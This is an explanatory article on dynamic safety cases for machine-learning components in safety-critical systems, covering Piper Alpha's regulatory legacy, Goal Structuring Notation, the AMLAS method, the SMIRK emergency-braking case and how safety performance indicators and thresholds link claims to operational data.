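# Dynamic safety cases for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

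## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms, medical devices and road vehicles, often because regulators require one before the system can operate. Assurance case is a broader term that also covers arguments for other properties, such as security. In a dynamic safety case, engineers keep checking the claims against operational evidence after approval and revise them when necessary. This approach is especially relevant to machine-learning components, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, because they can encounter conditions in use that nobody tested.

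### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that must be true for the safety case to hold. An argument connects claims so that lower ones support higher ones, and evidence such as test results, calculations and inspection records supports the lowest. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, illustrates the difference between argument and evidence with a design that has two redundant channels. The argument is that two channels are enough if they fail independently. The evidence is a set of failure-rate calculations and an analysis of faults that could disable both channels at once. The safety case needs both, because the calculations don't explain why independence matters and the argument doesn't show that the channels are independent.

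Claims also need context, which defines their terms and scope. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support. If an assumption is false, any claim that depends on it loses its support, even if every test was sound.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) points out that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable but cannot prove it. Such an argument is always open to defeaters, which are reasons or findings that, if true, undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The idea goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument included "rebuttals", the circumstances in which a claim might not hold. Hawkins asks people who write safety cases to look for defeaters after each new layer of the argument, partly to meet the criticism that they tend to collect only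 favourable evidence.

### From prescribed rules to argued cases

Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters. Hawkins names three in Britain: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Piper Alpha is the standard example because it changed the law for a whole industry.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion in Piper Alpha's gas compression module started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. At the time, inspectors enforced one set of rigid rules on every installation in the British North Sea (*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). They had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the courts had convicted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the underlying causes were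 failures of communication and weak management control, and that the authorities had put too little effort into auditing how Occidental managed safety. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, reported these findings to the House of Commons on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

Cullen's main proposal was to make each operator responsible for assessing the hazards of its own installation and presenting the result to the regulator as a safety case. The case would cover the operator's management system, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. No new installation would start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Regulations would mostly set goals and leave the operator to choose the measures, although Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. The government agreed, and by November 1995 the Health and Safety Executive had accepted a case for every installation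 in British waters, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*.

The reasoning behind the change applies well beyond oil. A prescribed rule covers the hazards its drafters had in mind, and a company can comply with every rule while missing a danger peculiar to its own plant. Under a safety case regime, the company has to find that danger and explain what it has done about it. The United States kept a prescriptive approach offshore, and Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes the calls for something closer to the British system after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. A similar shift has now reached driverless cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of United Nations rules for these cars. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated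 Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

The division of work is much the same across industries. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, such as the operator of an oil platform, the manufacturer of a vehicle, or the team that delivers equipment to the Ministry of Defence. Independent assessors review it, and a regulator or certification authority decides whether the system may enter service, and under what limits. Wilson and colleagues observe that a customer weighs safety against cost and function, while a regulator looks mainly at safety, and that a case written for all its readers at once can become hard to follow.

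### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

The reasoning in a long safety case tends to be hard to follow when written as continuous prose. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw the argument as a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the current notation. In GSN, claims appear as goals and references to evidence appear as solutions.

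In an invented example, a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle on the roads of a university campus at up to 20 km/h. A camera and a neural network detect pedestrians ahead, and the shuttle brakes for them. A separate laser scanner triggers an emergency stop when anything comes very close. Because they rely on the scanner as a backup, the company's engineers allow the detector to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Their argument for the detector has seven elements.

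| Element | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal, G1 | Rectangle | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe for use in the campus shuttle. |
| Context, C1 | Rounded rectangle | "Acceptably safe" means within the limits on missed and late detections in the shuttle's hazard analysis. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over the two ways the detector can contribute to a collision: missing a pedestrian, or reporting one too late. |
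| Assumption, A1 | Oval marked "A" | The shuttle runs only in daylight, without fog, snow or heavy rain. |
| Sub-goal, G2 | Rectangle | The detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in the shuttle's path. |
| Sub-goal, G3 | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | The detector reports each pedestrian it finds early enough for the shuttle to stop. |
| Solution, Sn1 | Circle | Test report: 8 misses in 20,000 encounters with pedestrians, filmed on campus in daylight. |

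Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run from G1 to the strategy, from the strategy to G2 and G3, and from G2 to the test report. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of" and link C1 to G1 and A1 to the strategy. The diagram may not contain loops, because a goal in a loop would support itself. The test supports G2 because 8 misses in 20,000 is a rate of 0.4 per 1,000, below the limit of 1 per 1,000. The hollow diamond under G3 shows reviewers that this goal still lacks support and the case is unfinished.

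By drawing the arrows, the engineers assert that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. SCSC stresses that the notation only documents such an assertion and does not make it true. A reviewer of the shuttle's case could raise at least three defeaters:

- Passengers report that the shuttle repeatedly failed to see a wheelchair user. This counts directly against G2.
- The people who labelled the test film overlooked some of the same pedestrians that the network overlooked, so the true number of misses is above 8. This weakens the evidence.
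- The detector sometimes reports a pedestrian who is not there, and the sudden braking causes a cyclist behind to hit the shuttle. G2 and G3 could both be true and G1 still false, because the strategy left out a way of causing harm.

### Components that learn

The detector is a learning component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers. For the detector, these are images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and those answers. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer has none to check.

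The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls such a component an "AI/ML constituent" and includes in it both the trained model and the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. This matters for a safety case because a detector with a faulty image-scaling routine is unsafe even if its network is sound. According to EASA, one of the main challenges is showing with enough confidence that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen.

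How a component changes after approval depends on when it learns. A frozen model keeps the same parameters in service, so the version on the road is the one the reviewers assessed. The safety argument for it can still fail if someone discovers a flaw that was there from the start, such as the badly labelled test film, or if the surroundings, the rest of the system or the way people use it changes. Developers of a periodically retrained model use new data to train and release a new version, perhaps every few months. Each release is a different component, so somebody has to decide which old test results still apply to it. A model that learns in use adjusts its parameters during operation. Its behaviour can change from one journey to the next without a new release, and no reviewer has examined the exact version that is running.

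### Operating conditions and shifting data

Assumption A1 is a crude form of an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed and approved to operate. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) treats an ODD as a combination of activity, environment and system state. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, and one operating context is taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind.

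Older safety cases also held only under stated conditions, but a pilot or driver usually decided whether those conditions applied. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that an autonomous system has to take over this job. It must not start a trip outside its domain, and it must respond safely when events suddenly take it outside that domain, such as fog forming mid-journey. A1 would therefore be better as an additional goal, supported by its own evidence, that the shuttle detects fog and stops.

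Evidence can become invalid even when the system stays inside the domain, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) gives an example from the taxiing system, whose neural network uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline. Its developers trained the network in clear and overcast weather. The anomalies it later encountered included a runway intersection with no painted centreline, shadows and obscured markings, none of which involves a change from those weather conditions.

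A shift can be just a change in how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 pedestrians in the shuttle's test were children, and that the detector missed 2 of them and 6 of the 19,000 adults. The miss rates are 2 per 1,000 for children and about 0.3 per 1,000 for adults. Then a school opens beside the campus, and half the pedestrians are now children. If both rates stay the same, the overall rate rises from 0.4 to about 1.2 per 1,000, which makes G2 false even though the model hasn't changed, the weather is fine, and A1 still holds.

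### Fixed and dynamic cases

A fixed safety case uses evidence gathered before approval, and its owner revisits it only for a scheduled review or a planned change to the system. The owner of a dynamic safety case decides in advance which observations in operation would count against each claim, monitors the system for them, and revises the claims or the system's permitted use when necessary. The owner usually links a claim to observations through a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold.

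*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the term "dynamic safety case", with an example from aviation. Dynamic cases differ from fixed ones in degree, since owners of fixed cases also update them. Offshore operators in Britain, for example, originally had to revise and resubmit theirs every three years, a requirement that the government relaxed in 2005. But in the traditional view, as Denney, Menzies and Pai describe it in their account of static assurance, an argument that has to change because of operating experience was invalid to begin with. Similarly, the definition of a safety case in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, mentions only evidence from activities during development (quoted in Koopman and Widen).

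Evidence from operation can lead to action on two time scales, which Denney, Menzies and Pai call the inner and outer loops. The inner loop runs during a mission, such as a single flight or car journey. While the aircraft taxis, software estimates the probability that the aircraft will stray beyond the permitted distance from the centreline, flags camera images unlike those in the training data, and can trigger a contingency action. The safety case does not change during the mission. The outer loop runs between missions, when engineers compare what happened over many missions with the probabilities in their risk assessment. If the two differ, they change the assessment, the argument or the system.

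Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, make a similar division for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. During a patrol, the robot slows when the radiation dose passes one threshold and halts when it passes a second. After an update or a run of persistent alerts, engineers would gather the logs and the affected goals, classify the goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, and plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones. The team has so far built only the pre-deployment part of this scheme.

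The two loops also need different amounts of evidence. One foggy camera image is reason enough to stop the campus shuttle. But to judge whether the shuttle's detector still misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, engineers need records of thousands of encounters and a way to identify the pedestrians it missed.

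## Why do fixed safety arguments fail for learning components?

A fixed safety argument can be sound when a regulator accepts it and false a year later, even if nobody made a mistake. Test results for a learning component support a safety claim only while conditions such as the road's appearance, the vehicle's speed and the model version match the argument's assumptions. These dependencies are easiest to see in a carefully built argument.

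### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building such an argument. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide the method into six stages that engineers work through as they develop the component. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made GSN pattern. The paper's running example is a neural network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

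| Stage | Evidence | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role, with the safety requirements that fall to the component | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the model, with expert reviews or simulations showing that they capture the safety requirements | A mean average precision (a combined score for finding objects and placing them correctly) of at least 0.90, across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
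| 3. Data | Separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, with checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | German images, minus those with signs that UK roads don't have, plus synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and the internal test results | A choice between candidate models that trade missed signs against false ones |
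| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development and, where feasible, mathematical proofs about small changes to the input | The density of fog at which the score falls below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions, checks of the hardware and software, and integration test results | Repeated tests after compressing the model to fit the car's computer |

Each piece of evidence depends on others. The verification results support the safety claim only if the test images resemble those the system will see on the road, and the limits on the model matter only if the hazard analysis identified the right hazards.

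AMLAS makes some provision for later change. Engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update, and the argument pattern includes a claim that a through-life process will deal with any violated assumptions. The log identifies which assumptions to watch, but it doesn't show that anyone is watching them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development, and Paterson and colleagues themselves list through-life monitoring as an open question.

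### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers, a group of Swedish companies and researchers, published the code, the data and all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS requires, because researchers had no complete example to study.

SMIRK's radar first reports any object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds. A neural network then searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with the training data. SMIRK does not brake if the two differ too much. This check is meant to prevent sudden braking, which the driver could not counteract, for a harmless object such as a traffic cone.

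The top claim is that the recognition component meets its safety requirements within a deliberately narrow operational design domain. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear weather, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK need not recognise someone lying on the road.

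Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The developers had kept the human figures in these images out of the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
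| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the anomaly check. But the check also rejects some real pedestrians, which raises the number of misses. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met every requirement. This is doubtful, because the 2.3% in the last row is within the limit given in the results but more than twice the limit in the written requirement.

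The team also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before one collision, but was still travelling at almost its initial 16 metres per second in the other. Neither collision violated the top safety requirement, which is to start braking when a collision is imminent. In 13 further scenarios with geometric shapes instead of people, SMIRK never braked.

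### Four kinds of change

Suppose that a carmaker developed SMIRK for real roads, with an equally thorough safety case. Four kinds of change could then undermine the argument.

**The surroundings change.** The argument relies on the claim that the test data adequately represent the conditions of use. SMIRK's images contain eight human figures, including one child and one road worker. If the road authority issued new protective suits with hoods, the network might fail to recognise people wearing them. The claim would then be false, even though the weather, road and speed were all within the approved conditions.

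If SMIRK missed a pedestrian, there would be no visible sign, because it runs its anomaly check only after the network has found a pedestrian. A driver who brakes in time may never learn that SMIRK would not have braked. The developers first applied the check to the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but they dropped that version because it could not pick out the geometric shapes.

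Engineers can more easily handle a change in how often familiar conditions occur if they have written down their assumptions. *CUBICS* (2026), a framework for estimating the performance of learning components from field data, gives each component a contract that states assumptions, such as how often each kind of weather or lighting occurs, and guarantees about failures in each situation. With a separate estimate for each situation, engineers can recalculate the overall risk when the mix of situations changes. The owners of the campus shuttle could have done this when the school opened, because they had separate miss rates for children and adults. The method doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to separate.

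**Operators loosen the limits.** Practical drift is the gradual loosening of safety measures in use, which raises risk before any accident shows it. According to Denney and Pai, it usually starts with trade-offs between safety and performance that look harmless, such as letting a self-taxiing aircraft stray further from the centreline to clear the runway sooner. They compare it to driving above the speed limit with the flow of traffic, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier. Unlike changes in the surroundings, they note, practical drift comes from inside the system.

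This could happen with SMIRK. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, just inside the 80-metre range for which the developers set their limits. If a delivery company raised its vans' top speed to 90 km/h after a trouble-free year, the vans would cover 100 metres in 4 seconds, and the radar would trigger the network to recognise pedestrians beyond the approved range. In the tests, SMIRK missed the child in 24% of the images from beyond 80 metres.

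The vans would still stop in time in almost every case. If they brake at 8 metres per second squared, they need about 39 metres to stop from 90 km/h. A detection at 80 metres therefore leaves 41 metres to spare, compared with 54 metres under the old limit. The statement about top speed is the false one, and the only visible effect is shorter journeys. Each month without an accident makes the old limit look overcautious, and the company may relax another restriction, for example by letting the vans drive at dusk.

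**The model changes.** *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues), a forerunner of AMLAS, ties the safety claim to one model and its data, requirements and operating environment. After an update, the model in use is no longer the one that was tested. The update is visible because somebody has to release it, but a loss of safety may not be. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a successful adaptation is not evidence that the update preserved safety.

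A modification can affect some pedestrians much more than others, as the anomaly check in SMIRK did. With the check, misses of the adult woman in the test data rose only from 74 to 87 in about 69,000 images, while misses of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600 in about the same number. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. The pedestrian figures all moved through the same set of scenarios, so about a third of the close-range images should show the road worker. That implies a miss rate of roughly 8% for the road worker, above the 7% limit, although the rate for all pedestrians together is 3.2%, well below it. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children and found that they were met.

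Rolling back to the previous version may not restore safety either. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a paper on long-lived robots, points out that a rollback restores the old parameters but not the environment in which they worked.

**A situation arises that nobody listed.** AMLAS explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. An unlisted hazard makes that assumption false, even if every test result is correct. *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* (Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge) gives examples from driving, including sinkholes, hand signals from police officers, and combinations of unusual events.

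Paterson and colleagues report a case in which a team had applied AMLAS to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Once the system was in use, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had not included: the system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue. This would count as a success in a tally of correct diagnoses, so finding the hazard required looking at how clinicians used the output. The discovery led the team to reassess the original hazard analysis, but on the road, a collision may be the first visible sign of such a gap.

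### Why conventional software suffers less

SMIRK contains both kinds of software. Ordinary code uses an object's distance and relative speed to calculate whether it is less than 4 seconds away. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the lines that implement it and test values just above and below the threshold. The calculation is equally valid at night and for a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes, provided the radar measures correctly.

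Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The requirements call for the component to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the network learned from images of just three pedestrian figures. Its behaviour depends on about 7.5 million parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement. In AMLAS, the data therefore take over much of the role of a written specification. If the data include no people in hooded suits, the specification omits them too, and nobody can find the gap by reading the code.

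The difficulty comes from untested inputs rather than randomness. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that a model that does not learn in use always gives the same output for the same input. But a single high-definition camera frame contains about 6 million values, so a car on the road practically never receives exactly the same input twice. Engineers have to use the results on tested images to infer how the network will treat other images.

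Updates are also easier to check in conventional software. A programmer who changes the 4-second threshold knows which line changed and can find the requirements that depend on it. Retraining can alter parameters throughout a network, and *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* cites earlier research showing that hidden dependencies make the effects hard to bound. Conventional functional safety standards offer limited help because, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) observes, they have not dealt with the peculiarities of learned software.

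Conventional software has an advantage over learning components mainly when the surroundings or the software itself changes. A higher speed limit or an unlisted hazard can undermine an argument about hand-written code just as easily, although reviewers can read the code to work out what it would do.

### The traditional objection

Denney and colleagues describe a traditional standard by which a safety argument that keeps changing was never valid. A good safety case covers the worst credible conditions, so ordinary variation in weather or traffic should not affect it. Denney and Pai favour dynamic assurance but also insist on designing for the worst credible effects. They are wary of systems that trade safety against performance according to the situation, because such trade-offs can start practical drift.

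This objection is right about some failures. The campus shuttle's argument failed when the school opened because it limited only the average miss rate. Had the engineers required at most 1 miss in 1,000 for children and adults separately, the detector would have failed its original test, with 2 misses among 1,000 children. They would have had to improve it before approval, and the school's opening would not have affected the argument. A separate limit for each figure would likewise have drawn attention to SMIRK's road worker. Making revision too easy is also dangerous, because an owner who relaxes a claim whenever measurements contradict it lets the safety case drift along with the system.

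But designing for the worst case requires knowing what it is. A bridge engineer can calculate the heaviest load and be fairly sure that lighter ones are safe. Images have no such order, so a detector that copes with dense fog may still miss a person in an unfamiliar uniform on a clear day. Listing all the conditions is also impractical. The stop-sign example has only six features with three or four levels each, but these give 1,728 combinations, without counting different roads or backgrounds. Paterson and colleagues accept that tests are unlikely to achieve complete coverage for most real systems, and they say that researchers are still working on how to show that an operational design domain is complete.

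The objection also fails when developers replace the model. The old argument may have been valid for the old model, but the new model needs its own evidence. Partly for this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification based only on a snapshot before deployment poorly suits systems whose models and surroundings change.

The traditional view is correct that practical drift does not require revising the safety argument. The delivery company should return to 70 km/h or produce new evidence that 90 is safe. But the company has had no accidents to make it reconsider, and the safety case will not lead to a correction unless someone compares its speed limit with the vans' actual speed.

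## How is a safety claim tied to measurements in operation?

The delivery company's speed limit is easy to check because the limit and the vans' actual speeds are both numbers. Most claims are harder to compare with what happens on the road. For example, the claim that the test data adequately represent the conditions of use contains no quantity. Before anyone can monitor it, engineers have to decide which observations would count against it and how many would be enough to reject it.

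### The 2015 proposal

In 2015, Denney and colleagues proposed making these decisions part of the safety case. In the slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli describes the proposal's aim as continuously computing confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and proactively updating the reasoning about that safety.

An example from aviation shows why this might be necessary. Habli presents pages from a Boeing 757 quick reference handbook, which contains checklists for when something goes wrong, first as printed and then with pilots' annotations. A safety argument that cites the printed checklist may describe a procedure that crews no longer follow exactly. Habli also quotes the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

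The proposal has four principles. Assurance has to continue after approval because safety depends on operation (continuity). Engineers should look for precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as for faults (proactivity). They should be able to assess current confidence from operational data (computability), although Habli leaves open how much automation and formal notation this requires. They should also keep the argument well formed as it changes and mark unfinished parts as open tasks (updatability).

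Engineers repeat four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Suppose a drone's safety argument assumes light air traffic. The engineers first identify this assumption as a source of uncertainty, which the proposal calls an assurance deficit, and link it to a quantity they can observe, the number of aircraft in the area. They then monitor that number, along with maintenance data and incident reports. They analyse the data by checking whether the number has crossed a threshold, and revise their confidence in the claims that depend on the assumption. Finally, they respond by changing the system, its environment or the argument.

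Software could carry out some responses automatically. Under one of Habli's sample rules, if traffic density reaches a number *n*, the software removes every part of the argument that relies on low density. Under another, if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence for that claim. Neither rule makes the drone safer by itself, and somebody still has to decide whether it may keep flying.

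In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) object that this early research did not explain how to define the monitors, collect the data, link violations to the safety case or respond to them. Habli's rules cover part of this, but not how to determine *n*.

### What makes a figure a safety performance indicator

Airlines and aviation authorities have long used safety performance indicators (SPIs). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, now requires them in the safety case.

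Denney and Pai distinguish measures, metrics and indicators. A measure is something engineers can observe directly, such as the position of a taxiing aircraft. A metric is a value calculated from measures, such as the number of times an aircraft has run off the side of a runway. An indicator adds a threshold and an exposure, the amount of operation over which the threshold applies, for example no more than 1 runway overrun in 1 million taxi operations. UL 4600 also requires a link to the safety argument, so that comparing the metric with the threshold helps show whether a particular claim holds. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) therefore stress in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* that a metric alone is not a safety performance indicator (SPI).

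The campus shuttle's emergency stops illustrate how an SPI differs from an ordinary performance figure. The operator might count them because passengers dislike sudden braking, and would be pleased to see the number fall. Engineers would turn the count into an SPI by tying it to goal G2, that the detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the detector has already found a pedestrian, the backup laser scanner should rarely have to stop the shuttle, so more than, say, two scanner stops for pedestrians in a month would count against G2. A fall in the number would no longer be good news in itself, because a faulty scanner would also lower it.

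Ratiu and colleagues explain that a breach of an SPI means the claim is false, but the claim can also be false without a breach. For example, if the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, the scanner has nothing to react to.

### Early warnings and outcomes

Lagging indicators count outcomes that have already happened, such as crashes or system failures. Leading indicators give warning before a serious loss. One example is the shuttle's scanner stops. Another is the number of classifications a model makes with low confidence, an example from *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026). UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

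In 2023 Denney and colleagues described a chain of metrics for an aircraft that lands using a camera and a neural network. At the top is the number of short landings per 10,000 landings. Below it is the number of flares (the nose-up manoeuvre just before touchdown) outside the required ranges, followed by the number of failures to estimate the aircraft's position during the descent. At the bottom is the network's precision over 10-second intervals. The lower metrics can be measured on every flight, while a short landing may not occur for years.

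A lagging indicator also records only the outcomes somebody chose to count. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco logged at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later raised the number to 74. Often a car had held up a fire engine or ambulance without crashing, by stopping when it could not handle the situation. A company that tracked only collisions would have recorded few of these incidents. An average for the whole city would also have hidden that 11 of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country.

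Leading indicators may not predict harm. For example, a detector might make more low-confidence classifications every evening without missing any more pedestrians. UL 4600 therefore strongly recommends comparing the risk that leading indicators predicted with the outcomes that lagging indicators later recorded, and recalibrating the leading ones.

Herd and Heinemann distinguish SPIs that engineers update continuously from those they update after an event, such as a major software release, or at long intervals, such as a judgement of whether the training data are still representative. They suggest gradually giving less weight to old results so that stale evidence does not dominate.

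### From a claim to a trigger

According to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, engineers have often monitored whatever data was available or relied on their own judgement of what mattered. The paper proposes deriving the monitors from the safety argument instead. For each element of the argument, engineers ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it.

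Their example is the object detector of a driverless car. The safety case claims that the detector meets a safety requirement, and it supports this claim with test results. The engineers proceed as follows:

1. They write down a possible defeater as a "challenge claim". Here it is that the performance observed in operation does not satisfy the requirement.
2. They name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge, in this case measurements of the detector's performance on the road.
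3. They decide what to monitor in order to find that evidence: pedestrians that the detector misses, across the whole fleet.
4. They choose a criterion for judging the observations, the number of misses per 1,000 miles.
5. They set the trigger. It is reached when the rate exceeds the one in the test results by 10%.

The same procedure produces very different monitors for other parts of the argument.

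| Claim | What would refute it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test cases are sufficient for the car's operating context | The actual context differs from the predicted one | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
| The test platform represents the real car | Someone has modified the car since the tests | Change reports for sensors and processors | Notice of a modification |
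| The development process makes the detector sound | The car is running different software | Software version | An unapproved version |

Only the triggers for missed pedestrians and camera images require measurement. The other two depend on whether a change has happened, so a person could monitor them by checking a list of modifications. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy deliberately include such procedures because they want each monitor, whatever its form, to follow from the safety argument.

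A breach of the 10% trigger means that the test results may no longer describe the detector, and engineers then investigate. The detector comfortably exceeded the safety requirement in the tests, so a rate 10% worse would still satisfy it. A breach therefore doesn't always have the meaning that UL 4600 gives it. A company can fit the trigger into the standard's definition by stating one claim that the detector performs as it did in the tests and another that it meets the safety requirement, each with its own threshold.

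After an investigation, engineers may rebut the counter-evidence instead of acting on it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest they might do so if there have been no significant incidents, or if other subsystems still compensate for the shortfall. The second reason is much better, because a lack of incidents can hide practical drift. A rebuttal should therefore include evidence that the other subsystems do compensate.

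Engineers can't attach an SPI to every claim in a long safety case. Laxman and colleagues narrow the choice by asking experts how far they accept each lowest-level claim and how much information they have to judge it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty is 1 minus the information score. In their example, a system that steers cars through construction zones, three of the five claims exceeded the permitted uncertainty of 0.2. The team then examined the doubts about these claims and defined SPIs where only data from the road could resolve them. One claim, that the variables for controlling steering and speed are well defined, needed two SPIs, for the upper and lower limits of the controls. The method saves effort, but a claim that experts are wrongly confident about gets no SPI.

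### Setting the threshold

Denney and Pai derive thresholds from a target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of an accident per unit of operation. If the target is 1 runway overrun per million taxi operations, the threshold for the corresponding indicator is 1 overrun in a million operations. Engineers can then divide the target among accident scenarios and the safeguards against them. If an event is allocated a probability *p* per mission, its threshold for *k* missions is *k* × *p*, so an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should occur no more than 5 times in 5,000 missions.

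When engineers divide a target among different operating conditions, the overruns allowed under each condition must add up to no more than the target. In Denney and Pai's example, 10% of taxi operations take place in low visibility on a wet runway at dusk, and the indicator for these conditions allows 1 overrun in 100,000 such operations. A million taxi operations would include 100,000 of these, so this indicator alone accounts for the entire target of 1 overrun per million. If engineers set the same limit for nine other, equally common sets of conditions, every indicator could stay within its threshold while the total reached 10 overruns per million.

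A threshold based on test results has to allow for chance. The campus shuttle's detector missed 8 pedestrians in 20,000 encounters. With the 10% margin that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use for their fleet, the shuttle's engineers would investigate after 9 misses in the next 20,000. But even if the detector and its surroundings had not changed, the probability of at least 9 misses would be about 41%. The margin is practical only when a fleet is large enough for its engineers to expect several hundred misses.

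Alternatively, the engineers could wait until the count exceeds the G2 limit of 20 misses in 20,000 encounters. False alarms would then be very rare, but the engineers might not notice a real problem. For example, after the school opened beside the campus, they would expect about 24 misses in 20,000 encounters, but the actual count could still be 20 or fewer by chance.

| Trigger, in 20,000 encounters | Chance of an alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm after the school opens |
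|---|---|---|
| 9 or more misses | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 14 or more misses | 3% | 99% |
| 21 or more misses | 0.01% | 76% |

With the last trigger, G2 would be false and the indicator would still show no breach about a quarter of the time. The middle trigger is the best of the three, although it is below the limit in the claim. These figures assume that misses are independent, that the test gave the true rate, and that somebody discovers every miss.

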